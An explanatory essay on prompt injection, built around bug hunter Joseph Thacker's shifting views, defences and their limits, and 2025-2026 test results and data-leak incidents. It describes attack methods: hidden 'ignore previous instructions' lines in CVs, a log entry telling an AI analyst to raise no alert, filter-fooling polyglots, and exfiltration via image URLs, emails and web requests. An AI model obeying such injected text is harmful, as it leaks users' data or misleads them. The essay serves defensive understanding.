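# Joseph Thacker on prompt injection as an unsolved security problem

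## What prompt injection is and where Thacker locates the flaw

Prompt injection is an attack on software that relies on a large language model, an AI system that writes text by predicting what comes next. In this attack, text from an untrusted source makes the model act against the wishes of its developer or user. For example, a hidden line in an email might lead an email assistant to forward private messages to a stranger. The term dates from 2022. Nobody has a complete remedy, and security specialists disagree about whether prompt injection is itself the flaw or only a way to exploit one.

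Joseph Thacker, also known as rez0, is a full-time bug bounty hunter, someone who reports security flaws to companies for payment. He also works as an AI red teamer, attacking AI systems to find their weaknesses. By his own count, he has submitted more than 1,400 vulnerabilities through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two platforms that pass such reports to companies.

### One stream of text

The developer of an AI application writes a system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation. The user types a request. The application often fetches relevant outside content too, such as a web page, an email or a company document. It then joins all of this into what Thacker, in his February 2025 guide to hacking AI applications, calls a "mega prompt". The model continues that text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

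Developers can put markers around the outside content, and model makers can train a model to rank the developer's text above everything else. Both measures help. But David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes them in his December 2025 NCSC article, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, as attempts to impose a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that doesn't make one. The model only predicts the next token, whichever kind of text it is given.

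In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile text into the application. Bruce Schneier's 2024 essay *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* mentions a car dealership's chatbot that someone tricked into selling a car for one dollar. Indirect prompt injection reaches the model through content it reads. David C's example is a recruiter who has a model score CVs against a job description. One candidate, who never touches the recruiter's software, hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. Most of the argument below concerns indirect injection, because the person using the application has done nothing wrong and the model may have that person's access to email, files or money.

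### SQL injection and its cure

Security people tend to explain all this by comparison with SQL injection, an attack nearly thirty years old. SQL is the language in which programs put questions to a database. A bank's website might look up a balance like this:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'alice'
```

If the program builds that line by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, a visitor can type `x' OR '1'='1` to close the quotation early and make the rest of the input part of the command. Since one always equals one, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns everybody's balance.

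A parameterised query prevents this attack. GitHub's *Thinking beyond SQL injection* (2022) shows the same lookup with a question mark in place of the name, `WHERE user_name = ?`. The program fixes the structure of the command first, then supplies the name separately, as a value. Our visitor's input now produces a search for a customer called `x' OR '1'='1`, who doesn't exist, and no other string entered as the name can change the command either. Placeholders give this protection for ordinary values. GitHub notes that some parts of a query cannot take a placeholder, so developers still have some checking to do by hand.

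A parameterised prompt would need a slot whose contents the model could read but never treat as an instruction, and nobody knows how to make one out of natural language. Schneier compares the situation with the telephone network of the 1960s, when AT&T sent its control tones down the same line as callers' voices and callers could get free calls by blowing a toy whistle at the right pitch. AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but the vulnerability remained until a new standard in the 1980s moved the commands to a separate channel. Schneier sees no equivalent fix for language models at present, because people want the data to affect what the model does, as when it summarises an email. He expects that someone will eventually find a way to separate data from instructions.

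### Thacker's view from 2023 to 2025

The earliest post on prompt injection in Thacker's list *All things AI* dates from April 2023. That August, he published a longer text for developers, *PIPE* (Prompt Injection Primer for Engineers), which called prompt injection "the highest profile vulnerability in AI-powered features and applications" (Thacker, 2023). In *Bringing clarity to questions about Prompt Injection Security*, Thacker (2023) says he wrote the primer because people loved discussing the attack but found its real impact on an application hard to understand. According to the primer, the risk depends on two things, untrusted input and "impactful functionality", meaning access to private data or the power to change something. A short note makes an exception for deceiving the user, which requires only untrusted input. Thacker was fairly hopeful in 2023 and thought programming languages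 might one day come with libraries that dealt with the problem.

Thacker was less hopeful by the February 2025 guide. Its tables cover dozens of attacks, and for many of them he repeats that there is currently no complete fix. He also says that prompt injection can be either a vulnerability in itself or the delivery mechanism for a more traditional one, which he calls a confusing nuance. He applies this distinction unevenly. If a model leaks data because a chat program automatically previews links, he blames the link previews, but if a web page leads a model to misuse another of its tools (functions it can call, such as one that sends email), he blames prompt injection. In a passage about chatbots that promise refunds, he says that in information security a vulnerability would have a fix, whereas these problems have only mitigations. This is hard to reconcile with the tables, where he had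 just listed several unfixable problems as vulnerabilities.

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, posted on 24 November 2025, Thacker says he used to treat prompt injection as a stand-alone flaw that somebody could fix, but has changed his mind. The title overstates the change, since he acknowledges in his first lines that prompt injection can be a vulnerability, though it is almost never the root cause. He now treats prompt injection as normally a delivery mechanism, which the February guide had presented as one of two possibilities.

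None of the ten posts Thacker published on his blog between January and August 2026 revises this position. One of them, a July list of bugs that he and a partner found with an AI hacking system, includes a $500 finding named "Data exfiltration via markdown image rendering". The name does not include the term "prompt injection". Exfiltration means sending private data to an attacker.

### The 95 per cent and the rest

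Thacker argues that around 95% of the time, the actual vulnerability is what the application lets the model do with the output of an injection. He imagines an assistant that reads email. Nearly the same malicious message can make it leak the inbox through an image link, an outgoing email or a web request. Each leak needs its own fix, since blocking images doesn't stop outgoing email. Thacker therefore counts three bugs that share one delivery mechanism.

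The 95% is Thacker's estimate, and he gives no count to support it. He looks for bugs in applications that have something worth stealing and a way to get it out. Someone who spent the same years testing CV screeners or shopping assistants might well give a lower figure, because the damage in those products is often just a wrong answer.

The remaining 5% concerns wrong answers. Thacker's example is an AI analyst that reads a company's security logs and raises alerts. Attackers can often write into logs, because a server records parts of what visitors send it. Thacker's February guide had already sketched a message telling any AI that processes the event to treat it as known testing traffic and raise no alert. If that works, the analyst makes the wrong judgement, but no data leaves and no tool runs, so an outside control has nothing to block. Thacker says that only a human reviewing every alert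 could help, which would defeat the purpose. But the human would have to review the events that produced no alert, which is much more work. Conventional detection rules running beside the model would still catch attacks that somebody had written a rule for, but a company buys an AI analyst largely to catch the others.

The same poisoned log can fall under Thacker's main rule when the product is different. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) tested eight models as debugging agents, which read cloud logs and run commands to fix the problems they find. Shah put 32 attack payloads in the logs and ran each five times, giving 160 trials per model under each of three sets of instructions. Under what Shah calls the active condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the attacker's command word for word, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2% of trials. If the developer requires a person's approval for every command,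 the agent can't do this damage on its own, even when the attack fools the model. Shah counted commands, not missed alerts, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often an AI analyst would fall for the message in Thacker's example.

### What the label costs a bug hunter

Bug bounty programmes generally pay the first person to report a flaw and close later reports of it as duplicates. Thacker complains that some programme managers treat several reports as one bug because they all mention "prompt injection", although the reports describe different flaws with different fixes. Bug hunters then lose money, and developers work on the wrong problem. He advises naming the report after the flaw the developer can fix, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

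Thacker says openly that the confusion costs him and his friends money. He also sits on HackerOne's advisory board of hackers and sells AI security testing, so he has reason to prefer a scheme in which one weakness in a model yields several bugs that qualify for payment. But his central claim doesn't depend on trusting him, because anyone can check that turning off images doesn't affect outgoing email.

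### Miessler's objection

The security writer Daniel Miessler, a friend of Thacker's who had given feedback on the 2023 primer, had argued this question with him before the post appeared. The day after it was published, Miessler (2025) answered yes in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*

He begins with SQL injection, which the industry universally calls a vulnerability, not merely an attack vector, because the database cannot tell the structure of a query from the data a user supplied. Prompt injection comes from the same confusion, so it should have the same label. The comparison can be taken further than Miessler takes it. SQL injection also leads to very different harms, since an attacker may read a database, alter it, or run code on the server. Security people do not conclude that the real flaw lies in each of those harms and that the injection only delivers them.

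An organisation may also decide to accept a risk. Miessler's example is the Pope, who has to walk among thousands of people. Being close to a crowd makes him vulnerable, even after everyone has accepted it as part of the job. An application that must take in human language likewise remains vulnerable after the risk is accepted.

Finally, Miessler fears that if everyone calls the weakness inherent, nobody will look for ways around it. Someone might think of a body double or a hologram if they regard the crowd as a vulnerability, but not if they regard it as just part of the job. Miessler stresses that the language model is only one component of an application, so engineers could in principle reach the application's goals with a different one. He mentions ideas borrowed from cryptography, such as signed instructions, as well as separation in hardware.

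This last argument is the weakest of the three because it is a prediction about researchers' behaviour and Miessler gives no evidence for it. David C thinks it is very possible that no one will ever fully mitigate prompt injection, but in the same article he calls the search for mitigations a vibrant area of research. Thacker does not ask anyone to stop looking for mitigations either.

Miessler also concedes some points in his notes. He writes that human speech has no equivalent of a parameterised query, which makes the problem much worse than SQL injection. He recalls asking Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, whether a solution was near. Altman thought it would take a fundamental advance in computer science, and Miessler agrees. His position on bug bounties is close to Thacker's. He thinks a report should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact, because a bounty programme exists to deal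 with specific, acute problems, while a company's security engineers have to think about the whole system.

### Who has to fix what

The official terminology doesn't settle whether prompt injection should be called a vulnerability. Miessler cites CWE-89, the number for SQL injection in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of flaw types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Prompt injection has its own number on that list, *CWE-1427*. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* (2024) dates the entry to 19 November 2024, so the equal treatment Miessler asks for already existed when he wrote. But MITRE describes everything on the list, including *CWE-89*, as weaknesses "that can become vulnerabilities", and Thacker could easily accept that wording. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, sides with Miessler on the label. In his blog series *Prompt injection*, he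 calls it a class of security vulnerabilities.

The NCSC adopts most of Thacker's remedy but keeps Miessler's label, with its David C calling prompt injection a class of vulnerability. According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the agency had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might be the "SQL injection of the future". David C now calls the comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect a fix like the parameterised query. He prefers to compare it to the confused deputy, an older term for a high-privilege program that a low-privilege user tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that a language model is "inherently confusable". A designer should therefore assume that an attacker who can reach the model can reach all its tools, and should limit those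 tools with safeguards that do not depend on a model.

Much of the disagreement between Thacker and Miessler is about two senses of "root cause". Removing the injection would stop all three email leaks, while removing image loading would stop only one. In that sense the injection is the deeper cause, and Miessler is right. Thacker means a cause that somebody can remove now, which for the email assistant is the image loading, the unapproved email or the open web request. Both men would probably recommend the same repairs for this application.

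They would disagree about an application in which the developer has closed every known way out. Thacker would say that no vulnerability remains, while Miessler would say that there is still one, which the company has chosen to accept and should keep on record. This matters in practice because applications change. The February guide warns that each new tool can raise both the likelihood and the impact of an injection. A team that no longer lists prompt injection as a vulnerability has less reason to check again when someone adds a calendar or a payment function six months later. Miessler's approach seems safer for a company's own security engineers, but Thacker's terms are clearly more useful for a bounty programme.

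The label also affects who has to fix the problem. In the guide, Thacker divides responsibility much as cloud computing companies do. The model's maker and the application's developer share the job of making the model resist hostile input, while the developer is mainly responsible for permissions, tools and what happens to the output. A developer might blame the model's maker for a report headed "prompt injection", but could not do so for one headed "unauthorised email sending".

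Developers do not always dismiss prompt injection, though. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, listed 29 individual vulnerabilities under the number for prompt injection in November 2026. GitLab, which makes software for managing code, had filed one the month before. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a logged-in user could insert text into an AI agent's instructions and possibly cause commands to run under other users' names. GitLab traced the fault to the way its own product assembled the conversation and fixed it there. Thacker's 2025 post barely allows for a case like this, in which a flaw labelled as injection really is one and the application's developer fixes it, even if he would approve of the developer doing so.

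Neither label leads to a fix for the AI analyst reading poisoned logs. Thacker advises improving the system prompt, the input filters and the model's training as far as possible, then accepting the remaining risk. David C takes a stricter view, that if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

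## Whether filters, prompts or better-trained models can fix it

Thacker recommends several ways to keep hostile text from reaching a model or to make the model ignore it, but he describes all of them as partial protection.

### Rules, filters and resistant models

The easiest defence is to add a rule to the system prompt telling the model to ignore instructions found in web pages. Developers can also put delimiters (markers) around the outside text. In his November 2025 post, Thacker says that this helps and that developers should do it, but that attackers can usually get past it. He compares the work to whack-a-mole, because the developer keeps adding rules as new misbehaviour turns up. He thinks rules work better for more modest goals, such as making it a lot harder for a user to extract the system prompt.

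A program can also delete known attack phrases before the model receives them. In his February 2025 guide, Thacker calls this the simplest mitigation and probably one of the least effective. Models are so good at working out what someone wants that an attacker can reword a blocked phrase or leave part of it out. Blocking probably works best against invisible text. Some attackers write in Unicode tag characters, which people can't see but models can read. A program can remove every character in that range, so rewording the attack doesn't get around the filter.

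Pattern filters match groups of similar phrases instead of exact ones. Thacker expects them to work better than a list of blocked strings, though he gives no figures. The attacker still chooses the wording, so a pattern that catches one version of an instruction may miss another.

Trained detectors are separate machine-learning models that learn from past attacks to flag new ones. Thacker says their quality varies a lot, but he is sure they are the future and expects some company to sell a fast, accurate one as a service. For images and audio, he suggests rounding pixel or sound values, which would leave a picture looking almost the same but disrupt a hidden message. He offers this as an idea for someone to develop.

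Finally, a developer can choose a model trained to resist attack. Thacker's example is the Cygnet family from the security firm Gray Swan. He says some Cygnet models have never been jailbroken and may be the best option for an application that must never be prompt injected. But a jailbreak is usually a user's own attempt to get forbidden output, so resisting jailbreaks is only indirect evidence that a model would resist instructions hidden in an email. The Cygnet models also refuse more requests.

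### A filter built from a language model

Thacker had considered more ambitious filters in April 2023, the first of which he called a "prompt firewall". A language model would inspect the input and reject anything that broke the service's rules, and a similar check on the output would look for secrets. He thought GPT-3.5 was already fast and cheap enough to make this worthwhile.

Thacker's favourite idea was a "contradiction model". It would be given the service's purpose, such as building a website, and would judge whether an incoming prompt contradicted that purpose. The advantage over a list of bad phrases is that the developer can describe what the service is for without having to predict attacks.

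Thacker himself raised the main objection, that a filter made from a language model can be tricked by the text it inspects. He described a "polyglot" attack, in which one message contains an instruction for the filter to report that the text is safe, followed by a malicious task for the main model. He still thought a firewall might be worth having, but warned readers that he was not an expert in language models and that his ideas might not be feasible.

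The contradiction model can also miss attacks that present the malicious action as a step towards what the user wants, such as a form that must be completed before a meeting can be moved. Nothing in the attacker's text openly contradicts the stated intent. This trick was common in the tests described below.

### What a 99% filter is worth

Suppose a filter stops 99% of attacks, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it stops 100 attempts in a row is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance that at least one gets through is therefore

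1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If a filter stops 99.9% of attacks instead of 99%, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds falls from 63% to about 10%. But the attacker can raise it back to 63% by making 1,000 attempts, and sending another 900 emails costs very little.

Real attempts are not independent, which can change the answer in either direction. Many attacks are near copies of each other, so a model that resists one will probably resist the rest. But an attacker who learns from each failure can make the hundredth attempt much better than the first.

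Test results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 illustrate the first effect. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%. If the attempts had been independent, the chance would have passed that level by the eighth. Presumably some test cases were easy to attack and almost nothing worked on others. Anthropic's safeguards lowered the figure at 200 attempts to 57.1%.

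### Attackers who adapt

Researchers often test a defence against a fixed set of old attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that this is the wrong test, because a real attacker studies the defence and changes the attack. The group, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences, each with a method they thought likely to work. Ten of the defences were relevant to prompt injection and two were aimed at jailbreaks.

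One method was an automated search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising attacks. Another trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, using a score for each attempt. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition. The first two defences in the table had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark, and MetaSecAlign had let through 2%. The table shows how often the automated search succeeded.

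| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks trusted text with delimiters | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detectors that flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Another separate detector | 71% |
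| MELON | Runs the agent again with a harmless request and flags any tool call that recurs | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded in all of them. Many of the attacks that got past detectors looked like ordinary office notes, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate mail.

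These results support Thacker's low opinion of prompts and filters, but the tests favoured the attackers. They had plenty of computing power, and their automated search received the detector's confidence score after each try, which an outsider usually wouldn't see. The success rates come from different benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the defences. The models tested were from 2025. Nasr and colleagues do not recommend abandoning detectors, since they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, a position close to Thacker's own advice.

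### Why markers and training fall short

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) offers a possible explanation. Model makers wrap each part of the text in markers that give its role, such as the user's request, a tool's output or the model's own reasoning. The paper examines whether those markers determine how a model represents the text internally.

They took ordinary web text, wrapped identical passages in the markers for different roles, and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only from the markers. They then took messages written by real users and labelled them as tool output. In four models, the classifiers still gave the user role an average probability of 76% to 88%, which means the style of the text had outweighed its marker.

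The same group tested how much this matters to an attacker by adding fabricated reasoning, written in the target model's own style, to harmful chat requests. When another model rewrote that reasoning in a different style but kept the argument, average attack success fell from 61% to 10%. Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones.

The drop to 10% comes from direct attacks, in which the user makes the harmful request, and the rewriting was meant to find the cause, not to serve as a defence. For web pages, Ye and colleagues ran a separate test of 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file while it summarised a page. They kept the malicious command the same and varied the text around it, for instance by stating who was supposed to be speaking. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% in the group where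 it registered most. Paraphrasing every web page might remove a telltale style, but an explicit statement of who is speaking could easily survive.

Their work also suggests a drawback to Thacker's whack-a-mole. The later a passage comes in the text, the less the model represents it as part of the system prompt, even if it has the right marker. Each new rule makes the prompt longer, so rules near the end may have less effect.

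Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injection mostly by memorizing what attacks look like, and they too call the result whack-a-mole. A model trained this way must treat every request to upload a file as suspicious, including the user's own. That could help explain why resistant models refuse more. Ye and colleagues ran their classifiers only on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), so the explanation may not hold for the largest models.

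### The email challenge

The results from the summer of 2026 are much more encouraging. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an AI assistant and try to make it reveal a secret. The assistant ran on Opus 4.6, with rules in its prompt against disclosing credentials, running commands or sending data out because of anything in an email. Willison reports that about 2,000 people made some 6,000 attempts and nobody got the secret.

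If attackers could usually get past a system prompt, somebody should have managed it in this challenge. The challenge doesn't show whether the rules or the model's training stopped the attacks, because it didn't include an assistant without the rules for comparison. Willison thinks the labs' training is making these attacks much harder, which matches what he has seen. He still wouldn't deploy a system if an injection could cause irreversible damage, since a more sophisticated attacker might succeed where 6,000 attempts had failed.

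The rules also suited the contest unusually well, because an assistant that must never act on an email is easier to protect than one that books meetings proposed by email. Prompt injection often succeeded against the same model when it operated a graphical interface.

### None in 720

The other striking result concerns Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. In its auto mode, a second model reviews the conversation before each action and checks whether the action matches what the user asked for. This is close to Thacker's contradiction model, except that it judges the agent's next action as well as the apparent purpose of the incoming text. If an attack's purpose is hidden in the text, it may still become apparent when the agent tries to upload a file.

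Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test the versions available on 17 July 2026. The testers used 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, which reduces the risk that anyone had trained the models on the answers. Willison quotes the finding that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

The true success rate could be above zero even though all 720 attempts failed. If the attempts were independent and resembled the attacks that users will face, the failures rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about 0.4%. At 0.4%, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

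The 720 attempts were not independent, though. They averaged ten per scenario, and ten tries at one scenario provide much less information than one try at each of ten scenarios. If all the tries at a scenario were sure to end the same way, the test would contain only 72 separate results, and the upper limit would rise to about 4%. The right limit is probably between that and the figure for 720 independent attempts.

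Neither limit applies to an attacker who invents a scenario outside the set. Nasr and colleagues had found defences that let through 1% or 2% of fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive ones. The Trajectory result is good evidence that auto mode stops attacks like those 72, but it can't establish how well auto mode would resist someone who spent a month studying it. In August 2026 a researcher reported a successful attack on auto mode, though Willison later accepted that it was not a classic prompt injection.

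### Other tests of recent models

Results for a single model can differ widely between tests. Attacks on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in none of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's tests. In Gray Swan's general test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. In PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks with attacks planted in them, the rate for Opus 5 was 10.0%.

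In November 2026, the same benchmark's attacks on newer models succeeded 2.4% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2, with margins of error between two and just over four percentage points. Fable 5.2 therefore did no better than Opus 5. The attacks succeeded 33.3% of the time against the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. These differences support Thacker's advice to choose a model carefully. PromptArmor sells AI security, so it benefits when the risk looks serious, but it based the attacks on ones its researchers had found in real products.

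Even a single system card can be read in different ways. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research laboratory Simula, describes the model and its safeguards as less effective at blocking such attacks. A developer choosing a model would do better to look for a test that resembles the planned product than to rely on one headline number.

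### What OpenAI and Anthropic say

According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. In June 2026 the company began offering a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which restricts outgoing network requests. On its help page, which Willison quotes, OpenAI warns that injected text can still reach the model in this mode and affect its behaviour or accuracy.

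Anthropic's staff sound more confident. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said in the summer of 2026 that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Boris Cherny, also on the team, called Opus 5 the company's "least prompt injectable model yet". Neither said that the problem is solved. In March, Anthropic had warned in its documentation for auto mode that the reviewing model might let some risky actions through, for example when the user's intent was unclear. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and he distrusts AI-based protections in general because they don't behave the same way every time.

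Detectors have improved, as Thacker predicted. His statement that attackers can usually get past a system prompt now looks too strong for the best-protected products, at least against attackers who don't adapt. But prompt injection has no equivalent of the parameterised query, so even if attacks rarely succeed, developers still have to decide what the model may do when one does.

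## The design rules Thacker recommends and how they have held up

Since 2023, Thacker has published rules for limiting what a hijacked model can do. In 2026, several products that followed only part of such a rule leaked data.

### The primer's two-part test

In the 2023 primer, Thacker gives developers a questionnaire for working out whether prompt injection threatens their product. To identify untrusted input, the developer first notes who can use the feature and whether it takes in anything its user didn't type. This includes web pages, error logs, other customers' questions and profile fields such as a postal address, because a stranger may be able to write in any of them.

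The other questions concern impactful functionality. The developer checks whether the feature uses other people's data, whether it can create, change or delete anything, whether it can contact outside systems, and whether it can look up internal company information. Each yes points to a particular harm. If the feature can contact outside systems, for example, an injection could send them private data.

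An internal tool that only administrators use and that reads nothing from outside passes the test, however powerful it is. A program that summarises web pages but has no private data or tools has nothing to steal, though a hostile page can still make it give a false summary. The primer's exception for deception covers this case and that of the AI analyst reading poisoned logs, which no design rule can fix.

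### Giving the model less access

Most of the rules in Thacker's primer are forms of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. The first is shared authorisation, which has the model work through the user's own login session so that it can fetch only what the user could. A customer who persuades a shop's chatbot to look up a stranger's order will then get an error from the database.

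This works well when the user is the attacker, but it does much less against indirect injection, because a hijacked email assistant has the same access as the victim, including to everything in the victim's inbox.

Thacker also recommends read-only access wherever possible, which stops a hijacked model from deleting records or changing permissions. It doesn't necessarily stop leaks, because a request to read a web page sends the page's address to whoever runs the site, and that address can contain private data.

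For products that run code, he recommends a sandbox, an environment cut off from the rest of the system, but warns that it would have to be nearly perfect. In 2023 he thought OpenAI had managed this with Code Interpreter, though he called it a hard problem.

His last rule is to limit how many requests each user can make. Some people use a company's chatbot as a free language model, and Thacker had heard of this costing a business as much as $25,000. He also noticed that his own attacks involved sending many slight variations of the same prompt, which a strict limit could detect or prevent. But the limit doesn't restrict someone who attacks by email, because they never log in and their hostile text arrives as part of the victim's normal use.

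In the February 2025 guide, Thacker adds limits on chains of actions. A developer can cap the number of tools the model calls in one turn, or require user confirmation before one action leads to another. He also suggests blocking further actions once an agent has browsed the web. If a page contained an instruction to send an email, the agent would then be unable to follow it. The drawback is that people buy agents to carry out chains of actions, such as finding a restaurant and emailing the details to a relative.

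### Who does the work

Thacker's guide makes the application's developer responsible for nearly all of this. In his table, the model provider is mainly responsible for the model's training and basic abilities, and shares responsibility for resisting attacks. A company such as OpenAI or Anthropic is both provider and developer when it releases its own chat product. Users should behave responsibly, follow their employer's rules and report flaws, but they aren't responsible for making the model resist attacks.

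Thacker compares this to a developer's duty to use a database vendor's parameterised queries, but model providers have no equivalent to offer. The table also doesn't mention that several of his fixes depend on users noticing suspicious approval requests.

The idea that security should not rest on the model alone is now common in the industry. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) covers practices for the model, the surrounding guardrails and architecture, the software that runs the agent, and the agent's tools. It comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft.

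### Three ways out of an inbox

The November 2025 post illustrates the rules with an email assistant. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the AI, which the model reads when the user asks for a summary of recent mail. In each of Thacker's three versions, the instructions are to include a login code in the summary, so the leak could also give the attacker access to another account.

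In the first version, the model adds an image to its answer and puts the summary in the image's web address. When the user's browser tries to load the image, it sends the summary to the attacker's server. Thacker says the application should ask the user before loading anything from outside, or give the browser a strict list of sites it may load images from.

The email application Superhuman had a list like this, but it included a Google domain where an attacker could collect the data in an image request. According to *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails*, the security firm PromptArmor reported the problem on Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the affected features the following Monday. The findings became public on 12 January 2026. Willison (2026) called the inclusion of that domain the root cause, and Thacker would describe it the same way.

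But Thacker's advice to allow "a small set of trusted domains" might not have prevented the leak, since many developers would trust Google. Developers also need to know whether an outsider can read what a request leaves on the site, which is easy to get wrong. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes a similar image leak from OpenAI's Codex to a Google form. PromptArmor reported it in April 2026, and OpenAI has since fixed it.

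In the second version, the assistant can send email, and it mails the summary to the attacker. Thacker's fix is to make the user approve every outgoing message.

According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork, an agent with access to a worker's email, files and chats, asked permission before sending an email or posting a message. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and that opening those messages could leak files. The attack worked in all five trials.

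The exemption let the first leak reappear in a different program, because Outlook and Teams could load outside images when they displayed a user's message to themselves. It must have looked harmless, since such a message doesn't go to anyone else. The files leaked even though Copilot Cowork worked with the user's own permissions, as Thacker's shared authorisation rule requires. PromptArmor's main remedy is for administrators to reduce what users themselves can access.

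An approval step has to show users what they are approving and come before the action takes effect. Copilot Cowork never displayed the content of the malicious message, even when the user clicked on the action, so merely asking for permission to send it might not have helped. The agent could also run scheduled tasks when nobody was there to approve them. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes another failure, since fixed, in which the product saved the model's edits to a document before the user approved them, so the data might have leaked before the user could refuse.

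In the third version, the assistant can fetch web pages and puts the summary in the address it requests. Thacker considers a ban on web requests the most secure fix and user approval of each request the next best. He also mentions letting the model open addresses the user has supplied but not ones it has made up. Superhuman had this leak as well as the first one, because its agent could open any address. Correcting the list of image sites would not have closed it, which supports Thacker's view that such leaks are separate bugs.

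Anthropic used a looser form of the address rule for Claude's web fetch tool, which also accepted links inside pages it had already fetched. A hostile site could therefore learn private details from the links Claude chose. Willison (2026) reported in July that Ayush Paul had used this to obtain a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by stopping the tool from following links inside fetched pages.

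Thacker's version of the rule would have excluded the links from the start. A cap on tool calls, like the one in his 2025 guide, would at least have reduced how much information the site could receive.

Even his version depends on knowing what the user supplied. Willison (2025) pointed out that many applications paste outside content into the message that the model receives as the user's. If a program accepts every address in that message, it may accept the attacker's. Developers using Anthropic's tool can also restrict it to a list of domains. Months before the Superhuman case, though, Willison thought it would be tricky to find domains that an attacker couldn't use to collect data.

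### What missing authorisation cost Meta

Krebs on Security (2026) reported on 1 June that attackers had taken over Instagram accounts by getting Meta's AI support assistant to link the accounts to a new email address. The assistant sent a code to that address, and the attackers used it to reset the password. The accounts they defaced included the Obama White House's.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says the company discovered the flaw on 31 May. The campaign had lasted nearly seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over 20,000 accounts*. Meta counted 20,225 people affected, but SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse* says the true figure may be lower because the count may include some owners who were recovering their own accounts.

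The attackers apparently didn't need to confuse the model. TechRadar's *Meta reveals over 20,000 Instagram accounts hacked and stolen* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that the tool "functioned as intended" and that a bug in separate code had left the email address unverified. Thacker's guide has a similar example, in which a user asks for someone else's data and gets it. He attributes that to improper authorisation and doesn't mention an unfixable weakness in the model. A few lines of ordinary code to check the email address could have stopped all of the Instagram attackers, including any that a more cautious model might have let through.

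Meta could not have applied Thacker's shared authorisation rule literally, though. People use account recovery because they can't log in, so the assistant has no user session to share. The developer has to require some other proof of identity, such as a code sent to an address already on the account. The attackers said their method failed on accounts with multi-factor login, which requires a second proof besides the password.

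### Whether people read what they approve

Thacker suggests user approval as a fix for all three email leaks. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes an experiment on how carefully people make such decisions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run.

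Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that the testers approved, while the testers caught only six that it missed. Using both would have stopped 943, barely more than auto mode alone.

The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

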